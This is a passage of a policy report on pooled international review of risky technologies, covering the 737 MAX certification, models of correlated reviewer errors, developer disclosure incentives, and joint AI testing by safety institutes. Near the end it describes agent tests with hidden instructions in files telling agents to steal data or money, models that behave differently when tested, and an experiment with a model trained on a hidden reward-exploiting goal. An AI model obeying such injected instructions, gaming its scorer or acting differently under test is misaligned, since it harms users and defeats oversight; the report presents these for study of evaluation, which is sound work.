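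The Boeing 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres it did not handle quite as the rules required. Boeing dealt with this by adding MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft. In October 2018, a wrong reading from this sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

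The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, had validated the MAX in March 2017, the same month the FAA certified it. Under an agreement with the United States, EASA concentrated on what was new or difficult about the design, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to it as new or critical. EASA had no obvious reason to ask about MCAS, although it had the authority to do so.

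For a country's first reactor, INSAG advises a review that concentrates on differences from an approved design. Any review of this kind depends on a complete and accurate list of those differences.

After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA invited foreign regulators to join a review of how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US transport accident investigation board, chaired this Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX.

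The FAA set the review's terms, which did not include deciding whether the MAX was safe to fly again. Boeing cooperated, although the team could not compel it to. Between about May and September 2019, the team met for four weeks in total, heard from FAA and Boeing staff, and spent two weeks reviewing certification records at Boeing. Members could make recommendations without having to agree on them.

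The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA had let Boeing engineers approve much of the design on its behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate work to manufacturers, who have expertise that the regulators lack, and the review team did not object to the practice. But the Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, only 24 of whom were engineers. Those engineers also had to cover the 747, 767, 777 and 787. The FAA at first kept responsibility for safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that responsibility to Boeing too. The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who were acting for the FAA.

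Meanwhile, Boeing had extended its MCAS software, originally designed for tight turns at high speed, to low speeds during flight tests. It did not update its safety assessment for the change because it judged high speed to be the critical case. It also assumed that pilots would promptly correct any unwanted movement, and did not fully consider how several simultaneous alarms might distract them.

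The description of MCAS was scattered among several certification documents, so someone reading them could easily have missed all this. Information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system. The review team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing may have briefed some FAA staff about MCAS, but the review team did not get to see what those briefings contained. The FAA had also asked the team to consider maintenance, but the team had no maintenance experts, so it could not judge whether maintenance training was adequate.

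Other regulators had already become less willing to follow the FAA. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, EASA on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then insisted on certifying Boeing's design changes itself and on reviewing safety-critical systems that it would normally have left to the FAA, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA EASA Relationship* (2019).

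This time EASA looked much harder. It audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer, and had its own pilots test failures in Boeing's simulator. Some of the results did not match what Boeing had documented. EASA also found that damage to a single bundle of wires could move the tail without a pilot's command, a danger the original certification should have caught. Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly in Europe again.

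According to EASA (2020), the work took around 20 experts about 20 months, or about 33 years of expert labour on one aircraft if they all worked full-time. For one type of failure, EASA still relied partly on tests by other regulators, because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

In January 2021, EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, said that his agency would do more of its own checking of American, Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021) reports him saying that EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved had been shrinking under the agreement with the United States. Two American congressmen wrote to the US transport secretary with concerns about the change, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021). EASA's size limits how much it can check, though. Ky had said in 2019 that an agency with 800 staff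 could not check every software analysis by manufacturers, only the parts critical to safety.

Few countries could spare 20 experts for 20 months. But a small country can wait for both the FAA and EASA to approve an aircraft, and it gains more from the second approval now that EASA does more of its own checking. A buyer of a Russian reactor or an American AI model might have no second experienced reviewer to wait for.

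### Few holders, weak powers or poor review

| | Smallpox | Origin of COVID-19 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held most of the evidence | The American and Russian governments | Chinese authorities and laboratories | Boeing |
| What reviewers could do | Inspect two sites under a resolution of WHO's members | Ask | Refuse to approve the aircraft (EASA) or examine records at the FAA's invitation (the joint review) |
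| What they missed or could not assess | Undeclared virus, and the possibility of making it from DNA | Whether there had been a laboratory accident | The danger of MCAS, until after the crashes |

Two rival governments hold all the declared smallpox virus, and both have admitted WHO inspectors for years, so having few holders did not in itself keep reviewers out. It may even have helped, since WHO could hardly inspect fifty laboratories every two years. The problems came from undeclared virus and from people who might obtain the virus without the declared stocks. Reviewers of AI could face a similar problem if they inspected the leading developers thoroughly while someone else trained a comparable model.

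WHO's weak powers were a large part of the problem in Wuhan. SAGO's scientists, however good, could not work out from journal articles whether a laboratory worker had fallen ill in late 2019. But WHO cannot force its way into the smallpox laboratories either, so its formal powers do not explain the whole difference in access. The United States and Russia want other countries to accept their keeping the virus, and WHO's inspectors mostly check routine procedures there. China had little to gain by sharing the Wuhan records, because WHO asked for them after a pandemic had begun, when an honest answer might have led the world to blame China for millions of deaths. Access is probably much easier to arrange before an accident than after one.

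The MAX is mainly a case of poor review. EASA could have refused to approve the aircraft in 2017, and Boeing needed its European customers. The FAA had even more power over Boeing but too few engineers to use it well. Better access to documents would not have helped much unless someone had the time and experience to connect the information scattered across them. The problem was worse because so few parties held the evidence, which left many countries relying on the same overstretched office in the United States.

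Three well-known cases cannot show how often reviews fail when one or two parties control the evidence. The cases also differ in technology, governments, stakes and timing, so the possible causes cannot be cleanly separated. EASA's two reviews of the MAX come closest to a fair comparison, because they involved the same agency, company and aircraft. But by the second review, 346 people had died and Boeing needed to get a grounded fleet back into the air, so it may have answered questions in 2019 that it would have resisted in 2016.

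## What formal models say about pooling experts

Formal models can change one factor at a time, so they can separate causes of failure that occur together in real cases. But some of their assumptions fit AI review poorly.

### Experts who read the same file

Suppose a health ministry asks 20 experts to estimate how often an AI model gives nurses a dangerous answer. If the experts' errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels out in the average. Averaging does not remove errors that come from a common source, because they push the estimates in the same direction.

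Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts with related errors is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula. Take n equally good experts, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The group is worth this many independent experts:

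n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters around the truth. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v / m. The average of n estimates whose errors have correlation r with one another has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. Setting the two variances equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

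| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 experts | Worth of 20 experts | Worth of 40 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 40 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts would still be worth slightly less than two independent ones. A ministry with 20 such experts would gain almost nothing by hiring 20 more, but a lot by lowering the correlation to 0.1, perhaps by having some of the experts run their own tests.

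Nobody knows what correlation to assume for reviewers of AI. Broomell and Budescu cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study they describe, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. That figure may overstate how correlated their errors were, because good forecasts resemble one another by being close to the truth. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' estimates with the true values and found only modest dependence between experts in how close they came. He also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

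Reviewers may also want a panel of AI models to grade test answers, because people can't read many thousands of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. The models were wrong on about one in eleven of the questions on which all nine agreed.

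Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were even more correlated among the accurate frontier models it tested. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

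### Bias in the developer's data

The formula assumes that experts' estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but a gap in the developer's data may push them all the same way. Suppose a model gives 5 dangerous answers per 1,000, but the developer's records show only 2 because its test left out a common drug. Each expert starts from those records and makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The typical error of the average of n experts' estimates is then the square root of 3² + 2²/n.

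| Who makes the estimate (invented numbers) | Typical error per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| One expert with the developer's records | 3.6 |
| Twenty experts with the developer's records | 3.03 |
| A thousand experts with the developer's records | 3.00 |
| One expert with unbiased records | 2.0 |

Adding experts does not reduce the bias of 3. A single expert with unbiased records does better than a thousand without them. The average of 20 experts would usually fall between 1 and 3, so the ministry would receive an estimate that looked precise but excluded the true figure. In that respect, the large panel is more misleading than the small one.

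*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts. As a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If one in ten developer files would mislead even an excellent reviewer, a very large panel will still misjudge one model in ten.

Broomell and Budescu offer some support for larger panels. In their model, experts weigh several pieces of evidence and add random errors of their own, and an extra expert typically helps more than an extra piece of evidence. But they assume the experts are unbiased, which a review body that relies on developers cannot take for granted.

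### One reviewer for everyone

A shared body can also make mistakes. Suppose a competent reviewer misses a dangerous flaw with probability 0.2. If three countries review the model independently, all three miss the flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one time in 125. If they all rely on one body that is no better than a single country's reviewer, they all miss it one time in five.

The three countries get this benefit only if they warn one another. If they don't share their findings, each still has a one-in-five chance of admitting the flawed model, the same as with a shared body. However, the shared body's mistake would affect all three at once.

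Pooling can also buy better staff, so a fair comparison has to let the quality of the reviewers vary.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Chance that each reviewer misses the flaw | Chance that nobody finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Three competent national reviewers | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| One shared body of the same quality | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Three understaffed national reviewers | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| One shared body with better staff | 0.1 | 0.1 |
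| Three competent reviewers who use the same file, which has a one-in-ten chance of hiding the flaw | 0.2 | 0.101 |

The well-staffed shared body is much less likely to miss the flaw than three understaffed offices. Five such offices would do better than the shared body, with a 0.078 probability that all of them miss the flaw, provided that their errors were independent and every government acted on a warning from any of them.

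Independence is hard to achieve when all the reviewers get their evidence from the same developer. The last row of the table assumes a 0.1 chance that the flaw doesn't show in the developer's file, in which case every reviewer misses it. Otherwise, each reviewer independently misses it one time in nine, so a single reviewer's overall chance of missing it is 0.2. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.101. Adding the second and third reviewers therefore roughly halves the risk, whereas with separate evidence it would cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.008.

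More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a safe model one time in ten, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of three independent reviewers will object. If a ministry rejects a useful medical model because of a false alarm, patients lose its benefits.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a related problem in hiring. Two firms choose from the same candidates, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. Under certain conditions, both firms choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people on average if neither did. The second firm has to take the next name from the same list, with the same errors, when a fresh ranking might have served it better.

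This is only an analogy for safety review, because two firms cannot hire the same person but forty countries can use the same AI model. The result also depends on the details of the market. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no severe loss of overall welfare in a different hiring model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared system could combine all the information that separate systems would have used and perform at least as well as they would.

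A review body could give two teams separate evidence and keep them apart until both had written down their findings. This would provide some of the benefit of independent reviewers, but the body would have to pay for much of the work twice.

### When a developer's silence gives it away

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has to hand over its file, but in practice it can often choose what to show. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why even a monopolist might show everything. In his example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may keep quiet about the number inside but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty.

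The same reasoning applies to a developer with safety results. Suppose model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If every developer stayed silent, the ministry would assume the average, 0.5, so developers above 0.5 would publish their results. The average of those still silent would fall to 0.25, so developers above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only the developer with the worst model has nothing to gain from publishing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a similar result for "persuasion games" and suggested regulated firms and their regulators as an example.

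A ministry could therefore get a developer to disclose everything by assuming the worst about anything it withholds. This works only if the developer cannot lie, disclosure costs it nothing, and the ministry knows the evidence exists and acts on its suspicion. If the ministry will adopt the AI model anyway, the developer has no reason to disclose.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) is about why managers withhold information. In the model, as described in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that they have none. By the same logic, an AI developer with bad test results can pass for one that has not run the test.

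Suppose a developer has evidence half the time, and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let T be the quality below which a developer with evidence stays silent. Two groups are then silent:

- Developers without evidence make up 0.5 of the total, and their average quality is 0.5.
- Developers hiding bad results make up 0.5 × T of the total, and their average quality is T/2.

If developers withhold evidence of quality below a threshold T, the average quality of all silent developers is (1 + T²) / (2 + 2T). A developer exactly at T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and T is about 0.41. About 29 per cent of the silent developers are withholding evidence. Their average quality is only 0.21, but the ministry treats them as 0.41 because it cannot tell them from developers who have no evidence.

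If developers had evidence 90 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.24. Requiring them to run standard tests would therefore expose more bad results, even if they did not have to publish any. It would also help to know which tests a developer had run. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. The EU rule that companies must report safety studies on genetically modified crops when they commission the studies should work in a similar way.

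The cost of disclosure also weakens the pressure to disclose. In another model in Smith's lecture, disclosing costs the firm a fixed amount, perhaps because it reveals trade secrets. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and disclosure costs 0.1, firms with quality below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.5 or more, no firm discloses.

A shared body could also help a ministry that has too much to read. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data. The seller then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A ministry with one official might see only the best five of a developer's 40 test results, while a body with 30 specialists could ask for all 40 and read them.

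Grossman also considered products whose quality nobody can check at the time of sale. The seller can offer a warranty, and buyers should suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI developer might agree to pay the ministry if a model's dangerous answers exceeded a stated rate. This would suit a state without expertise because the state would not have to judge the model in advance, though someone would still have to count the dangerous answers. Grossman assumes that failures depend only on the product, but a developer could reasonably object that they also depend on how clinics use the model.

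All of these models take the developer's knowledge as given. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) examines a sender who secretly chooses what to find out. A developer that expects a test in Tigrinya to reveal a problem might not run it, and could then truthfully say it had no evidence of one.

### When a threat to refuse would work

A developer has little reason to fear the ministry's suspicion unless it could lose business. If it cares only about money, it should grant access when:

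business it would lose by refusing × chance that states carry out the threat > cost of access

The cost of access includes staff time, delays and the risk that secrets leak. Suppose access costs a developer $30 million and each state's business is worth $2 million. These numbers, like those in the table, are invented.

| Who makes the threat | Business at stake | Chance that they carry it out | Expected loss | Does the developer grant access? |
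|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ministry | 2 million | 0.5 | 1 million | No |
| Forty states together | 80 million | 0.5 | 40 million | Yes |
| Forty states with few alternatives | 80 million | 0.3 | 24 million | No |

Pooling can make a threat of refusal work where it would otherwise be hopeless. It may also make giving access less work for the developer, which opens its files to one body instead of forty. But the threat works only if the developer believes there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that the states will carry it out. That chance is lower when there are few developers, because states with few other suppliers lose more by refusing.

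The forty states also have a free-riding problem. If the developer opens its files, every member benefits, including any that never meant to join a boycott. If the developer refuses, the members that carry out the boycott lose the use of the model. Each state would therefore prefer to leave the boycott to the others.

A developer can exploit this. Suppose it offers 15 of the forty members a discount of 200,000 dollars each to drop the threat, or 3 million in total. The other 25 members can still threaten an expected loss of 25 million, so the developer now expects to lose 28 million by refusing access, less than the 30 million that granting it would cost. Each of the 15 might accept even a small discount, because it keeps the model and can hope that the others will hold out without its help.

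The members could withhold the body's reports from any state that defected. This would discourage defection, but it would also leave a state without its own experts using the model with no review.

Even a united group may face a veto by the host state. A boycott would then only deprive the members of the model. They would have to persuade the host government, and 80 million dollars of one company's sales is unlikely to sway a government worried about national security. A host state can also help reviewers by ordering a developer to give access it would otherwise refuse.

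Developers may have leverage over reviewers too. Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw 80 per cent of the time, but depends on the developer for computing credits and so reports only half the serious flaws it finds. Governments then hear about a serious flaw 40 per cent of the time. A less skilled reviewer that finds such flaws 50 per cent of the time and always reports them would be more useful to governments.

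### When pooled review should fail

Together, these models suggest four conditions under which pooled review is likely to fail. Each leads to a prediction that evidence could contradict.

| Condition | What should happen | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers rely on one source of evidence | Extra reviewers add little, and the worst errors come to light through other sources | Extra reviewers with the same file often find serious flaws that earlier ones missed |
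| States cannot credibly refuse the product | Developers share little more than they publish anyway | Developers open their files to states that would buy regardless |
| The host state can veto access | Access changes with the host's policy, whatever the members threaten | Reviewers keep their access after the host objects |
| Reviewers depend on the developer for money, computing power or access | They report fewer serious flaws than independent reviewers of the same product | Both groups report similar numbers of flaws |

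The condition about refusal does not easily explain the smallpox inspections, because the United States and Russia admitted inspectors even though WHO's members had no product to refuse. The condition fits this case only if the potential loss includes reputation as well as sales. Including reputation is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because almost any decision to grant access could then be explained as fear of losing reputation.

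The prediction about shared evidence is easier to test. Researchers could plant known flaws in several AI models and ask teams of reviewers to find them. One group of teams would all get the same file from the developer, while each team in the other group would collect its own evidence. If adding a fourth or fifth team helped as much in both groups, errors from a shared source would matter less than the formal models suggest.

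### What the models leave out

Because real reviewers talk to one another, a panel may do better or worse than the formula predicts. One reviewer may notice the missing drug and tell the rest, or a confident senior member may talk colleagues out of a correct objection.

The formal models also reduce quality to a single number or flaw. An AI model may be excellent in English and dangerous in Tigrinya, so forty governments may want different tests and disagree about which refusals are worthwhile. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even evidence that reviewers collect themselves may mislead them.

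Most disclosure models describe a single sale. Grossman left out repeat business because he wanted to study the seller with the strongest reason to mislead. AI developers release new systems every few months and expect to sell to the same governments again, so they may admit to a bad result now so that governments will believe them later. Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, possibly because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. A small state that cannot threaten a developer's sales may still benefit from these motives, particularly if larger customers are watching.

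## International panels and joint tests of AI models

A health ministry deciding whether its nurses should use a particular model can get warnings from international panels of scientists and a testing method from the network of AI safety institutes, but neither will tell it whether the model is good enough.

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises existing research once a year under a General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025. Its members may tell governments what the evidence shows but not which policies to adopt, and they may not cover military uses. They have no power to test models or demand documents from developers.

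The UN considered more than 2,600 candidates for its scientific panel on AI, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them, and the Secretary-General recommended 40. The 40 come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest, and elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist.

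In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 people nominated to the UN's scientific panel on AI and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel can work without American support because it reads published research, but a body that wanted to test unreleased American models would find it much harder to proceed over the same objection.

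Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Other members, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud founder Wang Jian, have ties to AI companies. The Cartagena Protocol's expert group kept companies, and most of the experienced regulators, out of its decisions. The AI panel admits people with such ties and has them disclose their interests. This lets the panel use their knowledge, but readers have to judge how much the ties matter.

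The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes that AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety. Drugs and aircraft are independently assessed, but for frontier AI the public depends mostly on "developer goodwill". Some developers have begun to hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it.

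The panel's most useful conclusion for the health ministry is that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture in question. A minister can show that passage to a developer and ask for test results in the nurses' language. The panel did not assess whether any particular model meets this condition.

Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the panel for relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, even though the panel itself warns about developers testing their own models. It also accuses the panel of smoothing over disagreements that its mandate told it to document. The reliance on developers is hard to avoid, because a panel that only reads existing research cannot be much more independent than that research. Documenting disagreements would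 be easier. At the vote in February, Britain's representative had already asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The panel's next chance to document them is the annual report due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

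A separate group of scientists, also led by Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The latest full edition came out in February 2026. According to Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The experts had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The United States nominated a representative for the first edition, in 2025, but did not back the second.

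The experts write that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. Companies have published more about their plans than about how well they carry them out. Twelve had published safety frameworks in 2025, but implementation was mixed, according to a November 2025 update summarised in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). Like the UN panel, the experts do not recommend policies.

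The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report say much the same about testing, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than a ministry might assume. Bengio chairs one of the two groups and co-chairs the other, the groups read much of the same research, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for its point about developer goodwill. The UN panel adds most on subjects such as language and the position of poorer countries.

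### The testers' network

The network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where the members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, should draw on many kinds of people, and should be repeated as models change. A ministry could use these criteria as a checklist for judging someone else's assessment, although they do not set an acceptable level of risk.

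Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name fits the members' earlier work, which was mostly on methods of measurement.

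In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics the guidance covers, including how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep logs. France's institute published separate advice for evaluators with little money or time. It suggests first establishing who will use the result and what finding would change that person's decision, then starting with quick tests and doing deeper ones only if the quick tests find something. The health ministry could follow this advice without any specialists.

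### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Multilingual test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two models as agents and two in hacking tasks, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, in one of the three benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in many languages | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of private information, hacking |
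| Institutes known to have run models | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, the same set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4 per cent in the United States, 94.8 in Britain and 89.9 in Singapore. The teams compared their code and the model's replies, and found that they had set different limits on reply length and extracted the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

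That is good evidence for having more than one reviewer, because a ministry that relied on one laboratory would have had no reason to doubt a score of 89.9.

A reading test produced a larger gap, this time without anyone making a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the United States, 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The American testers had asked it to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the United States. A pass mark means little unless the government also specifies how to run the test. It should probably choose instructions close to those its own staff will use.

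For the multilingual test, which was much bigger, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with such things as violent crime, invasions of privacy and breaches of copyright. Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated the runs in Mandarin and Japanese. Native speakers then graded the replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average one model gave an acceptable reply 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English.

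The two models' performance in Kiswahili differed widely in most categories, by as much as 31 percentage points. This is the important finding for a ministry in East Africa, but the models are identified only as Model A and Model B in the published results, so the ministry cannot tell which one to avoid.

The institutes also used another AI model to grade the replies, and its grades differed from those of the human graders on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, an Indian language. It often gave too much credit for a warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, the tested model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human grader did not.

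Some requests were harmful in one country and harmless in another. Canada's graders found that one prompt about infringing copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Shared test questions need checking against each country's law, even when the translation is perfect.

For the agent test, the institutes built simulated tools, such as email and banking software, and gave two models 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one model and 23 per cent for the other.

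Those figures reflect the agents' competence as well as their safety. An agent could fail an innocent task by leaking a password or by being unable to use the tool, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of innocent tasks. Both models also date from 2025 or earlier, and agents have become far more capable since then. The test therefore provides little evidence about how safe today's agents are.

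AI graders did even worse with agents than with conversation. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders tended to be too lenient, and disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the multilingual test, a different AI grader had disagreed with people on no more than 5 per cent of the Kiswahili replies. A ministry that uses an AI grader should therefore check it against human graders again whenever the task or the grader changes.

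The members concentrated on methods in these exercises and did not intend any of them to produce verdicts. They used mostly open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's permission. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat its results as a sign that a model is "unsafe or appropriate for release".

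### States without an institute

Only members of the network have a documented role in the joint tests. India is not a member, so other countries' institutes tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute taking part. Reports on the multilingual and agent tests credit 46 and 70 people respectively, which gives some idea of how much labour a small state would need to run such tests alone.

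Even members had very different roles. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the agent test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, while Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Kenya gained experience and its staff are named as authors, but there is no evidence on record that it could repeat the test without Singapore. Canada, a richer country, had a role similar to Kenya's in the multilingual test, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. Either country may have preferred to specialise, and the published reports may leave out some of what they did.

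The researchers suggest giving every participant direct access to the models and responsibility for running and scoring at least one part of the test. This would be slower than leaving the testing to Singapore, but more countries would then be able to test the next model themselves.

A country can do some useful testing with few resources. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied speech recognition in two African languages using about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips, which a foundation grant paid for. Sunbird controlled the study's design and could publish what it liked. But none of the five projects that measured models' abilities reported access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed model. Teams like these can tell a ministry how well a released product handles a local language, but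 they would struggle to find a hidden flaw.

States without their own experts can also take part through a regional body. The EU's AI Office ran models in the hacking part of the agent test, so EU countries with no institute of their own were represented. The Office also has legal powers over developers that sell in Europe.

Leaders of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, agreed in October 2025 to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Singapore is the only ASEAN country in the global testers' network, and it has already tested models in Malay, which people speak in several neighbouring countries. It could share its tools and results with those countries fairly cheaply. But ASEAN has no law like the EU's that can make a developer cooperate, so its network would probably have to rely on open-weight models, ordinary customer access and whatever Singapore can negotiate.

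### How access and time change the findings

A 2025 Anthropic experiment suggests that reviewers find more when they have deeper access to a model. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the goal. The fourth team could only use the model as a customer would, and did not discover it. With one model and four teams, the difference could partly reflect skill or luck, but it is what one would expect if the best clues were inside the model and its training data.

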